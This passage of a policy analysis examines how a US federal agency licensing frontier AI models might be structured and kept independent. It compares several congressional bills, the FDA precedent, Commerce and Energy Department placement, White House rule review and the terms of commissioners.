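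Courts would also have less control. To weaken or set aside a rule that tightened the definitions or scoring, a judge would need clear and convincing evidence that doing so would create no major security risk, or that the administrator had exceeded the agency's authority. Another clause expressly authorizes the agency to make policy judgments about safety measures. This addresses the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court refuses to read sweeping powers into vague statutes.

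Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, called the bill the "most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" of his career. Mowshowitz defended most of it but agreed with Chilson that the 20% clause should go. Chilson's complaint that the agency would be unaccountable is only partly right. It would answer less to Congress and the courts than most agencies do, but it would still answer to the president, who could fire its head. Weakening the checks from Congress and the courts would leave more power with the White House, which works against the goal of an independent regulator.

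**Emergency powers.** Mowshowitz writes that the president could declare an AI emergency for up to a year, and Congress would have to approve anything longer. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, seize model weights, restrict access to hardware or stop all frontier AI work. Jason Green-Lowe, the group's director, wrote in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that emergency powers would lapse after two months without the president's approval. The two accounts are consistent if the administrator can act first and the president must then confirm the emergency, though neither writer quite says this.

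A president could use the emergency powers to stop a model that the agency had licensed, but not to release one that it had refused. To do that, the president would have to replace the administrator, which would be slower and more visible. The emergency clause therefore adds little to the risk that a president will push a dangerous model onto the market, but it is much more worrying as a way to punish a company for its politics.

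A year later the Center for AI Policy (2025) published a successor, the Responsible AI Act. It exempts developers that spend less than $1 billion on training. Private auditors would have to confirm that a model has adequate safeguards. A new Frontier AI Administration would then review the audit and could demand more before issuing a deployment permit. The agency could need fewer experts of its own, but it would depend on auditors. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as public companies do with their accountants, an auditor known for failing models may run out of clients.

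*A Framework for Federal AI Policy*, from the little-known policy group Aipolis, proposes the most insulated design, a self-funding commission whose seven members would serve fourteen-year terms and certify frontier models. The Federal Reserve's Board of Governors also has seven members with fourteen-year terms. Long terms give members less reason to court a president for reappointment, but after *Slaughter* they would not stop the president from dismissing a member in the second year.

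### The case against a new agency

A group of Stanford-affiliated researchers doubts that licensing would work, no matter who ran the agency. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* summarizes their study of disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argue that a rule can fail to prevent the harm it targets, or advance one goal while undermining another. For example, a regulator that wants to detect racial bias may need personal data that a privacy rule tells companies not to collect. At worst, licensing could make the public less safe by imposing costs on academics and small companies that do useful safety research.

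The researchers object to a new agency mostly on practical grounds. The government has too few people who understand AI, and licensing needs more of them than lighter forms of regulation do. A new agency might hire them away from existing ones. At least eight agencies already have powers over AI, so Congress would have to divide the work between them and the new agency, which would know less about medical devices than the FDA and less about lending than the banking regulators. The researchers would start with reports of harmful incidents and with private audits, supervised by a body like the board that oversees company auditors.

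Much of this applies more to a "superregulator" for all AI than to an agency that licenses a handful of frontier models. A developer with a billion-dollar training run does not clearly fall under the FDA or a banking regulator. A frontier agency also would not have to deal with the more than 120,000 models that the sharing site Hugging Face already hosted when the researchers wrote. Both kinds of agency face a shortage of experts, but the problem is worse for a frontier agency because it has to judge the hardest systems.

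Conflicting goals are a harder problem for advocates of independence. People accept insulated regulators most readily when the work is technical, such as checking whether a bridge will stand. If a licensing agency also has to decide how much bias to accept for more privacy, or how much risk to accept for faster medical research, voters have a good claim to some control over it. Its independence would be much easier to defend if Congress settled the main trade-offs in the statute and limited the agency to a short list of catastrophic risks.

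The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, opposes a federal AI licensing agency. Its paper *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* notes how friendly Altman and the senators were in May 2023 and argues that the United States already has the capacity to deal with AI's problems. That friendliness is a fair reason to worry about regulatory capture. The argument about existing capacity is weaker for frontier models, because no existing agency could refuse to license one, even if many could act after it had done harm.

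### What protects decisions at the FDA

Supporters of licensing cite the FDA more than any other agency. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined the comparison in "An FDA for AI?" (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run certain experiments and the government grants or refuses a license based at least partly on the results. They doubt that this system would suit frontier AI if Congress simply copied it.

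Unlike a pill, which has a fixed formula, an AI model can keep changing after release as its developers alter it and other companies build on it. Drug trials look for harms that doctors can count, but nobody can put a reliable probability on some of the worst harms from AI. The risk can also extend to people who don't use the product. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out approval regulation, but they think regulators could first learn from lighter rules and better testing methods.

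The FDA is also a strange model for an independent agency, because it has hardly any formal independence. By statute, the power to approve drugs belongs to the secretary of health and human services, who delegates it to the FDA's commissioner. The president can fire both at will. Yet for decades presidents mostly left individual drug approvals alone.

Procedure is part of the explanation. The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, drawn from well-controlled studies. Staff scientists review the data and put their reasoning in writing, and outside advisers often debate it in public. A company whose drug is refused can ask for a hearing and then go to court. A commissioner who overruled the scientists for political reasons would have to contradict a long written record.

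Reputation helps too. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, held up the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking its American distributor for better safety data. It later emerged that the drug had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad. Congress strengthened the FDA's powers in 1962, and Carpenter's history, *Reputation and Power*, traces much of the agency's later authority to its standing with doctors, scientists and the public. Companies also benefit from this standing, since doctors prescribe a new drug partly because they trust the FDA's approval.

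In the fall of 2020, President Trump wanted a COVID-19 vaccine before the November election, but FDA officials wanted about two months of safety data on at least half of the trial participants. The White House held up guidance containing that standard. In October the officials included it in papers for a public meeting of outside advisers, and the White House gave way. Nine drug companies had already promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines worked. They could have gained from an early approval only if people trusted it.

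At other times these protections failed. In March 2020 the FDA authorized hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 after Trump had promoted it, and had to withdraw the authorization in June. In 2011 Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius overruled the FDA commissioner, who had been ready to let younger teenagers buy an emergency contraceptive without a prescription. A federal judge reversed her decision in 2013. In March 2025 Peter Marks, the FDA's top vaccine official, resigned after the health department reportedly told him to quit or be fired.

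The FDA's expertise has not always protected it from industry influence. In 2021 it approved Aduhelm, Biogen's Alzheimer's drug, although none of the eleven outside advisers had voted that the main trial showed the drug worked. Congressional investigators later called the approval process "rife with irregularities".

An AI agency would find it hard to copy even the successes. It would start with no reputation, whereas the FDA earned much of its reputation by being right about thalidomide. It would also have no equivalent of the well-controlled trial, so a political appointee could more easily claim that the evidence was open to interpretation. Courts would often rule too late. The contraceptive case took more than a year, and a frontier model would be out of date by then.

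The courts are also a much stronger check on license refusals than on approvals. A company that is refused a license can sue because it has an obvious injury, but people who think the agency has wrongly approved a product often can't. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out a challenge to the FDA's rules on the abortion pill mifepristone because the doctors who brought it had not shown that the rules injured them. An AI agency that refused a safe model under pressure from a president would probably end up in court, but one that approved a dangerous model under the same pressure might not, unless Congress gave somebody the right to sue. This makes the model bill's public-interest deputy look more valuable.

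Reputation, expertise and procedure can therefore partly substitute for formal independence, but they do so best in an old agency with a clear legal standard. Formal independence would not have prevented all of the FDA's failures either. If the FDA had been a commission outside the health department, no secretary could have overruled its contraceptive decision. But removal protection for commissioners would not have covered Marks, who ran a center within the agency, and neither provision would have changed the decision on Aduhelm.

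### Agency design in 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals try to protect the agency's judgment in other ways. The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, so that it can develop measurement methods that both government and industry respect. Other officials would handle licensing and enforcement. If CAISI published its results, an official who licensed a model after a bad test would have to explain why. The FDA's scientific reviews restrain its commissioner in roughly the same way. The arrangement is promising, but CAISI also belongs to a cabinet department, and a secretary who disliked its results could cut its staff.

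A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper proposes regulating large AI developers instead of particular models. It argues that a regulator's main job, at least for now, is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks, and that watching the whole company is the best way to do it. This would address Carpenter and Ezell's point that a model keeps changing. Banking regulators work similarly and keep examiners permanently on site at the largest banks. But people who spend years inside one company may come to share its views, so conflict-of-interest rules would matter even more than in a system that judges one model at a time.

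Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) would have developers report confidentially to the government each quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and report material changes within four business days. The group fears that automated research could advance too quickly for any fixed schedule of safety-standard reviews. Regular reports would also make a licensing agency less dependent on what companies choose to reveal when they want a permit.

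In a 2026 article, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the administration's current handling of frontier models as a new licensing system and warns of executive overreach. It notes that in early August the administration reportedly finalized a "voluntary framework" for developers of the most capable models but did not publish it. The think tank considers the program voluntary in name only, because the administration had already used export controls against Anthropic, and other companies could infer that they risked similar treatment.

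Secret criteria are bad for independence even when the officials are good, because outsiders cannot tell a safety decision from a political favor. A statute that merely published the criteria and required written reasons for decisions would be a considerable improvement, even if the president could still fire everyone who applied the criteria.

Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thinks the discussion draft by Obernolte and Trahan was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but harmful on balance as written because it would have overridden too many state laws. This matters for independence because no president can fire a state attorney general, so state enforcement offers some insurance against a federal agency that goes easy on a favored company. Congress therefore gives up more by overriding the states when the federal agency's own protections are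 weaker.

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* objects that the commerce secretary alone would appoint the under secretary in charge of the act's new office, who could become one of the world's most important regulators of frontier AI.

Licensing also faces legal risks that appointment and removal clauses cannot fix. Mark and Scher, in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), examine challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment, and conclude that Congress can regulate AI effectively if it drafts carefully. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute had already attacked the Center for AI Policy's bill as an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it occurs. The law is unsettled on how far releasing a model counts as speech, but where a license does restrict speech, the Supreme Court has long required definite standards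 and prompt review by a court. A permit that depends partly on the applicant's "reputation" would be vulnerable to a challenge that its standards are too indefinite. Congress could reduce this risk by specifying exactly which tests a model must pass, which would also make it harder for a president to pressure the officials who decide.

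## Where the agency would sit in the government

Congress could set up an AI licensing agency as a commission outside the cabinet departments or as an office inside one of them. The two platform bills of 2023 would create commissions. Most later bills deal with frontier models and would give the powers they create to the Commerce Department, though Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Energy Department. The choice affects who can tell officials to grant or refuse a license, who can delay the agency's rules, whose lawyers take a company to court, and who requests the agency's budget from Congress.

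### The commission bills

Section 2111 of Warren and Graham's bill creates an "independent regulatory commission" and gives it the power to sue. Sen. Lindsey Graham's office calls it an "independent, bipartisan regulator" in a one-page summary. No cabinet secretary would supervise the commissioners, so a White House aide who wanted a platform's license revoked would have to persuade a majority of them.

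The phrase "independent regulatory commission" has legal effects. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency generally needs approval from the president's budget office before it puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies. The act lists the independent regulatory agencies and includes any similar body that Congress designates as one. A multi-member commission on that list can overrule the budget office by majority vote. From 1981 until 2025, presidents used the same list to decide which agencies' rules were exempt from White House regulatory review.

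The power to sue matters because the Justice Department conducts most lawsuits for federal agencies. If the attorney general won't file a case, an agency without its own litigation authority has little recourse. Some commissions have partial authority. The FTC, for instance, must offer most civil penalty cases to the Justice Department first, but can file them itself if the department doesn't act within 45 days. Very few agencies control their own cases in the Supreme Court. In 1994 the Court dismissed a case that the Federal Election Commission had brought without the solicitor general's timely approval.

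Warren and Graham's bill would also let the FTC and the Justice Department enforce the new law, according to the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (2023). If the commission were lenient with a company, another enforcer could still act. This safeguard was stronger in 2023, when two of the three enforcers were commissions whose members the president could not freely dismiss. The bill never left the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023).

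Section 4 of Bennet and Welch's U.S. Senate bill creates "a commission" and doesn't call it independent, although its five members and fixed terms resemble those of the FCC. Section 6(i) lets the commission collect any information it needs from platforms "without regard to any final determination" by the budget office under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Because the budget office's decision wouldn't bind the commissioners, they wouldn't need to vote to overrule it.

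This clause would help an AI agency mainly with industry-wide surveys. A question to a single developer usually needs no paperwork approval, and neither does an investigation of a particular company. But the budget office presumes that a survey of a whole industry, even a small one, reaches ten or more companies, which is the threshold for approval. A regulator that wanted every frontier laboratory to report how it secures its model weights might therefore wait months for approval, whereas section 6(i) would let it send the questions the same day.

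Other parts of Bennet and Welch's bill would make outside pressure easier to see. The commission would meet at least monthly, record every vote and try to hold its proceedings in public. An employee who reviewed a contested decision could not report to anyone working on investigations or prosecutions. These rules would bind the commission's chair as well as outsiders, and a department could adopt most of them.

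Both bills would leave the commission in the president's budget. A commission normally sends its request to the budget office, and Congress receives the figure the president has approved. Congress has sometimes required the original request as well, as it does from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which must send Congress a copy when it submits its request to the president. An AI commission with the same duty could show Congress what the White House had cut, though it would still depend on Congress to restore the money.

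### The executive order of February 2025

In 1981, President Reagan required departments to send major draft rules to the White House, but exempted the independent commissions. President Clinton kept the exemption in 1993, asking the commissions only to take part in annual planning. Lawyers at the Justice Department had long thought the president could apply the requirement to the commissions too, and in 2019 they said so in a formal opinion.

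On February 18, 2025, President Trump's order "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies" ended independent commissions' exemption from regulatory review. A commission must now send its significant draft rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing them. The office usually has up to 90 days to review a draft, and it can consult other agencies and return the draft for more work. The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks. It would also cover a new AI commission, even if the commission's statute called it independent.

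White House review applies to rules, not to decisions on individual companies' licenses. An AI commission would have to submit a draft rule on how much risk is acceptable in a model, but it could refuse to license a particular model without sending that decision to the White House. This protection is stronger if Congress writes detailed standards into the statute, because if the agency sets the standards by rule, the White House can influence every later license by changing that rule.

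Other parts of the order could affect decisions on individual licenses. It requires the chairs of commissions to consult White House policy offices regularly and to install a White House liaison. The budget director can set performance standards for the chairs and adjust how their agencies spend appropriated money over the year. Agency employees may not take a legal position that contradicts the president or the attorney general, in court or anywhere else. If an AI statute barred models that pose an "unreasonable" risk, and the attorney general read the word very narrowly, the commission's staff would have to apply that reading even if all five members thought it wrong.

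A later president could revoke the order, and Congress could try to override it by statute. Since 1974 Congress has barred other officials from requiring the SEC and several banking regulators to clear their testimony and legislative proposals before sending them to Congress. A similar provision could exempt an AI commission's draft rules from White House review. But after *Slaughter*, a president might argue that such a provision interferes with the president's control of the executive branch, and it's unclear how a court would rule.

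Freestanding status still prevents a department secretary from transferring the commission's staff, overruling its scientists or folding its budget request into a larger one. The Government in the Sunshine Act requires most commissions to deliberate in public, with exceptions for classified material and trade secrets. Decisions also need several votes, so a president who wants to dictate the result may have to replace more than one member, and those who leave can explain why in public.

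Congress's choice of decision maker may also matter in court. In "Presidential Administration" (2001), Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, argued that when a statute gives a power to a cabinet official, courts should usually presume that the president may direct how the official uses it. She did not extend that presumption to independent commissions, because Congress had deliberately made them independent of the president. *Slaughter* weakens this distinction between cabinet officials and commissions. But Congress could still state that only the commission may decide on a license, so that a licensing order signed only by the president would not be valid.

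### The Commerce Department bills

In April 2024, Romney and Senators Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that would require developers to get a license before deploying a frontier model. It left open whether oversight would go to a new agency, a department such as Commerce or Energy, or a body drawn from several agencies. Their December bill, which Senator Maggie Hassan also sponsored, assigned oversight to Commerce and replaced the license with a review that could end in a veto.

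The next House proposals also started from an existing office. President Biden's Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute, and President Trump's renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Neither change needed a vote in Congress. An office that exists only by a secretary's decision has almost no protection from the next secretary. Writing it into law at least means that abolishing it takes another law.

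Obernolte and Trahan's June 2026 discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, would have placed CAISI in the Commerce Department under a director appointed by the secretary, according to a summary from Trahan's office. CAISI would have written voluntary standards and licensed the outside auditors of frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft would not have required licenses for the models themselves.

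Later that month the House Science Committee advanced a separate Obernolte bill to write the center into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An amendment from the House Science Committee (2026) has the commerce secretary act through the under secretary for standards, who runs NIST. A center inside NIST would benefit from the institute's reputation for careful measurement. But it would sit two levels below the secretary, and either the secretary or the under secretary could overrule it.

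The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, doesn't mention CAISI and gives most of the work to an under secretary of commerce for AI security. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that only one line in the bill's definitions creates this post. No section establishes an office, so the secretary of commerce would decide how many staff the under secretary had and where they came from. The under secretary would have 180 days to issue rules for developers' safety frameworks and for auditors. White House review could take 90 days for the proposed rules and another 90 for the final ones, leaving no time within the deadline for public comment.

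The FRONTIER Act contains a registration requirement that resembles licensing. A large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement covers matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts, and the under secretary gets no power to reject a company because its model is dangerous. The penalty for ignoring the requirement is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which a company that spends billions on AI could easily pay.

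The under secretary's real licensing power is over auditors. A licensed auditor assesses each very large developer at least every six months and sends its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company can't rewrite a bad report before officials see it. But the under secretary must revoke an auditor's license on certain grounds, including that new technology has made its methods obsolete. In a fast-moving field, an official who wanted to get rid of a strict auditor could probably make that case. The bill provides for expert panels to advise on such decisions, but the under secretary doesn't have to follow their advice.

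Section 8 lets the secretary issue emergency orders suspending the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order can last 45 days. A final order can last up to 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on a new finding. This power resembles the power to revoke a license, although companies do not need a license under this arrangement.

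The secretary must consult the under secretary but doesn't need the under secretary's agreement. For a final order, the secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has published methods that bear on the question, so a secretary whose department has published none can issue the order without an assessment. A provisional order never requires an assessment. If the company asks for a hearing, the secretary or an officer the secretary picks conducts it. The government has the burden of proof, but the secretary, who issued the order, makes the final decision on whether the government has met it.

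A company can't challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional grounds. A secretary acting in bad faith could therefore keep a model off the market for up to 45 days without persuading a judge. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, but 45 days is long enough for a rival to release its own model.

Section 8 also limits the president more directly than any other provision in these bills. Federal officials, "including the President," could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under this section, and a company could sue to stop any other restriction imposed on that ground. The provision seems to be a response to the summer of 2026, when the administration held back Anthropic's models without a licensing statute.

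The clause would probably help a company that the White House wanted to punish, because the administration would have to make a written finding and eventually defend it in court. But it wouldn't stop the president from telling the secretary what to find. Officials might also give a different reason for a restriction, such as protecting trade secrets from China, and argue that the clause doesn't apply. The clause also doesn't address the opposite danger, a president who wants a risky model left on the market. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours, but the bill doesn't require the secretary to reply.

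The federal attorney general would handle enforcement, and Commerce could not sue in its own name to collect penalties or enforce an emergency order. State attorneys general who opt in could sue over violations of the reporting and auditing rules, but not of an emergency order. If the federal attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would pause while the federal one continued. A federal official friendly to the company could file a weak case and settle it for a small sum, and if the settlement counted as a binding resolution on the merits, the state could not resume its case.

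The bill has moved slowly. Kelley reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026) that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, was pushing in August for a September committee markup and new language on containing models. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The revision creates an Office of AI Security in Commerce. That would partly answer the complaint about the one-line definition, since Congress would establish an office as well as a title, but the office would still be within a cabinet department.

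Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported that neither outside evaluators nor models would need a license under the bill. The government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give the final decision to a federal judge with life tenure, who is more independent than any commissioner. But the judge could rule only on cases the government brought, and the government would not bring one if the president didn't want the model stopped.

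### The Energy Department bill

Hawley and Blumenthal's 2023 framework could have led to a commission, but their 2025 U.S. Senate bill puts its testing program under the secretary of energy. The bill leaves licensing to a later Congress, so the senators didn't have to see that placement as a retreat.

Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding and doesn't let the Energy Department regulate developers. It nonetheless calls the program a de facto regulatory scheme, because developers must hand over information or face penalties, and predicts that it would turn into active regulation. This seems likely, because by the time Congress considered the secretary's recommendations on licensing, the department would have the staff, the secure computers and a year of experience with the companies. Giving the licensing job to another agency would mean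 starting again. Senators who eventually want a commission should therefore be wary of treating the testing program's location as temporary.

The Department of Energy's national laboratories employ weapons scientists who can judge whether a model's advice on building a bomb would work, and who have the clearances to discuss the answer. The laboratories also run some of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Department of Commerce has nothing comparable, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) knows more about testing commercial AI models.

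The department is also a partner of the companies it would test. In November 2025 President Trump put it in charge of the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to speed up scientific research, and the following month it signed agreements with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. Because the department's main science program relies on these companies' models, its secretary has a reason to want them to pass. Commerce has a similar problem, since it runs a program to promote American AI exports.

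The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, and critics argued that it favored promotion. In 1974 Congress split the commission, giving licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to an agency that became part of the Energy Department three years later. Giving the Energy Department power over AI releases would again combine promotion and licensing in one agency.

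The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a freestanding agency, has also come under heavy presidential pressure. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to rewrite its rules and to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The same day, he told the Energy Department to start a pilot program, under its own authority, for test reactors outside its laboratories, with a goal of three running by July 4, 2026. Developers in the program could build a test reactor without a license from the commission. An AI commission could be bypassed in the same way if another department could approve models for "testing" or "research". A bill creating such a commission would therefore need an exclusivity clause like the FRONTIER Act's, written to cover approvals as well as restrictions.

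| | Freestanding commission | Office in Commerce | Program in Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can direct a decision | A majority of members | The secretary | The secretary |
| Who reviews draft rules | The White House, since February 2025 | The White House | The White House |
| Who controls litigation | The commission, if its statute allows, except usually in the Supreme Court | The Justice Department | The Justice Department |
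| Who submits the budget | The commission, through the president's budget office | The secretary, through the same office | The secretary, through the same office |

### The case for a department

Supporters of a department can fairly say that a commission would take too long. The agency can do nothing until the president has nominated, and the Senate has confirmed, enough members. Under Bennet and Welch's bill, several deadlines for rules don't start to run until the Senate has confirmed three commissioners. The bill also creates a council of companies, public-interest groups and technical experts to draft standards. The council would take between 180 and 360 days to vote on a proposal, and the public would then have 45 to 90 days to comment, so it could take up to 450 days to reach the commissioners' decision. The commissioners could write rules without the council, but ignoring it would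 invite criticism.

If a model were helping someone attack the electric grid, a secretary could issue an emergency order the same afternoon, and that speed would matter a lot. The need for speed is a reason to give someone emergency powers, but the same person doesn't have to decide on ordinary licenses. A commission could let its chair suspend a model for a few days while the other members prepared to vote.

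A new commission can build on an existing agency. President Ford signed the law creating the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in October 1974, and the commission opened in January 1975 with staff and rules from its predecessor. Congress could similarly transfer the staff of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to an AI commission. A new office in the Commerce Department without those staff might well take longer to start work.

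Agencies can share expertise more easily than authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays the Energy Department's laboratories for technical research but makes its own licensing decisions. An AI commission could likewise have the laboratories' weapons scientists test a model. The laboratories answer to the energy secretary, who could give the work a low priority, so the statute should require them to do the testing and set deadlines for it. Classified evidence would still be a difficulty, because a commission that can't explain a refusal in public loses one of the main advantages of being a commission.

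The strongest argument for putting the agency in a department is democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, so they know whom to blame if the commerce secretary allows the release of a dangerous model. A five-member commission spreads responsibility so widely that everyone may escape blame. Decisions about frontier AI could also affect war and the economy, which voters expect the president to handle.

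This argument is strong, but it holds only if voters can see what the secretary did. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary must report every order to Congress within three days and publish final orders, renewals and decisions to lift an order, but nobody has to publish a decision not to act. If an auditor warned of an imminent catastrophe and the secretary ignored the warning as a favor to the company, voters might not find out until after the catastrophe. Congress could fix much of this by requiring the secretary to answer every referral in writing within a few days and send a copy to the committees that oversee the department.

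A department can also contain an agency that the secretary doesn't control. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has been part of the Energy Department since 1977, but the law forbids officials elsewhere in the department to direct its members or staff. FERC's own lawyers can represent it in the lower courts. The energy secretary's budget request to Congress must show what FERC requested.

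In September 2017 Energy Secretary Rick Perry proposed a rule that would have given extra money to coal and nuclear power plants. He could put the proposal before the commission and set a deadline, but he couldn't adopt it. In January 2018 the commissioners rejected it 5–0, although Trump had appointed four of them. They also had for-cause removal protection at the time, so the case doesn't prove that the ban on direction would have been enough by itself.

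The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, part of the Treasury Department, is an example with a single head. By statute, the treasury secretary may not delay or block the office's rules, or intervene in cases before it, unless another law allows it. The president can still dismiss the comptroller. A provision like this limits interference from the secretary, who might otherwise get calls from companies about pending licenses, but leaves the president in charge.

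None of the Commerce or Energy bills has such a clause. Adding one to the FRONTIER Act would take a few lines, and it would fit Trahan's new office reasonably well. The secretary could keep the emergency power, while the head of the office decided on licenses for auditors, and on any future licenses for models, without instructions from the rest of the department. The office would have less protection than a commission, but this arrangement could preserve much of the speed and expertise that supporters of a department want.

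## How the agency's leaders would be chosen, and what ties to industry they may have

Forbidding a cabinet secretary to instruct the head of an agency does little to protect its independence if the person who appoints the head chooses someone who will do what they want without being told. The two platform bills of 2023 would give the agency five leaders, with rules on their party and length of term, while the FRONTIER Act would put one official in charge. Under either design, Congress must also decide how close the agency's leaders may be to AI companies, which is difficult because so many of the experts work for those companies.

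### Five commissioners or one under secretary

Under either platform bill, the president would nominate five commissioners, subject to Senate confirmation. They would serve five-year terms, no more than three could belong to one party, and the president would name one as chair. Techdirt (2023) objected to the five-member commission in Warren and Graham's bill, arguing mainly that existing agencies such as the FTC already did most of the work.

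The bills differ on when the first commissioners' terms end. Warren and Graham's bill would give the first commissioners terms of one to five years, so that one seat opens each year afterwards. Bennet and Welch's bill does not stagger commissioners' terms. This may be an oversight, since the bill does stagger the terms of its advisory council.

The bills also differ on how to cover gaps between commissioners. Warren and Graham's bill would allow acting commissioners for up to 210 days, while Bennet and Welch's would let a commissioner whose term has ended stay until a successor takes the oath. A commissioner appointed to finish another member's term could stay no later than the end of the next session of Congress, but the bill sets no limit for one who served a full term. This may be a drafting error, since the FCC's statute, which much of the wording follows, has a limit for everyone. As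 written, the bill would let a Senate that preferred the old commissioner to the president's nominee keep the old one in office for years by not voting.

| | Warren–Graham | Bennet–Welch | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Five commissioners | Five commissioners | One under secretary |
| Appointment | President, with Senate consent | President, with Senate consent | Commerce secretary alone in the July bill; Senate-confirmed in the November revision |
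| First terms | One to five years | Five years each | No fixed term in the July bill |
| Party cap | Three of five | Three of five | Not applicable |
| Gaps | Acting members for up to 210 days | Old member stays until replaced | Secretary picks a replacement under the July bill |

The chair matters because a new president can change the chair long before the majority changes. Bennet and Welch give the chair no fixed term, so a president could presumably make another sitting commissioner chair on the first day, as presidents do at the FCC. The chair would be the commission's chief executive, organize its work and speak for it to Congress and other agencies. The chair would also pick the managing director and the advisory council's members, subject to the commission's approval.

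A chair from the minority party could probably delay a vote on a license but couldn't win one. Only a majority of the sitting members could delegate the commission's powers to staff. The other commissioners could hire their own assistants outside the civil-service rules; without staff, a dissenter would find it hard to challenge a technical finding. Any of them could also send Congress a dissenting view on legislation.

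The July version of the FRONTIER Act let the commerce secretary alone choose the under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the president appoints all the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. It suggests that the difference is accidental, because the drafters seem to have changed the title of the June draft's CAISI director but kept the method of appointment.

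The revised act would put a single Senate-confirmed official in charge of the agency. One benefit of Senate confirmation is scrutiny, since a nominee has to disclose investments, agree in writing on which ones to sell, and answer senators' questions in public.

Senate confirmation would also make it legally easier to give the official some independence from the secretary. A department head may appoint only inferior officers, whose work a superior must normally be able to review. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges appointed by the commerce secretary had too much power for inferior officers, because no Senate-confirmed official could review their decisions. If Congress barred the secretary from overruling an under secretary whom the secretary had appointed, a company that lost a case before the under secretary could raise the same objection.

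A single head is still easier to replace than a commission. When a Senate-confirmed head leaves, the Federal Vacancies Reform Act usually lets the president name an acting head immediately. When the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau resigned in November 2017, President Trump gave the job to his budget director, Mick Mulvaney, a longtime critic of the bureau. Mulvaney ran it for just over a year without Senate confirmation for that post. If the bureau had been a five-member commission, the other four members would have kept running it.

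That act doesn't cover members of most independent commissions, so Warren and Graham's provision for acting commissioners is unusual. It would keep the commission's seats filled while the Senate deliberated. But people the Senate had never vetted for the job could vote on licenses for seven months, long enough for a frontier model to be released and superseded. Congress could reduce this risk by requiring that acting members come only from the commission's senior career staff and count toward the party cap.

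### How long a new president would wait for a majority

Suppose a Republican president takes office in January, when Warren and Graham's commission has three Democrats and two Republicans. One term ends each June, the president dismisses nobody, and the Senate confirms every nominee promptly. If a Democrat's term ends first, the president can appoint a Republican and give the party a 3–2 majority after about five months. Otherwise, the president has to wait for a Democrat's term to end, which happens almost two and a half years into the presidency if both Republicans' terms end first.

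If terms were assigned to seats at random, there would be a 60% chance that control changed with the first expiry, 30% with the second and 10% with the third. But a Democratic president who set up the commission shortly before leaving office could give the one-year and two-year terms to Republicans. A Republican successor would then use the first two openings to replace Republicans, and control would not change until the third.

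A company refused a license might wait five months for friendlier commissioners, but few could wait two and a half years, which is a very long time in frontier AI. Even in the five-month case, four of the five commissioners who heard the first application would still be in office in July. A new majority that wanted to reverse the decision would have to explain itself to colleagues who had seen the evidence.

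Assuming prompt confirmations is optimistic. When President Biden took office in January 2021, the FCC had two Democrats, two Republicans and an empty seat. He could name a Democratic chair at once, but the Senate didn't confirm a third Democrat until September 2023. An AI commission split 2–2 couldn't issue a contested license. The deadlock would block a model's release if the statute required a license first, but would let the release proceed if the commission had to vote to stop it.

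Without staggered terms, the timing of openings would depend on when the commission began. If the Senate confirmed all five of Bennet and Welch's proposed commissioners in July 2028, their terms would all end in July 2033. The president elected in November 2028 would have no seats to fill during a four-year term unless a commissioner left early, and the next president could fill all five seats six months after taking office.

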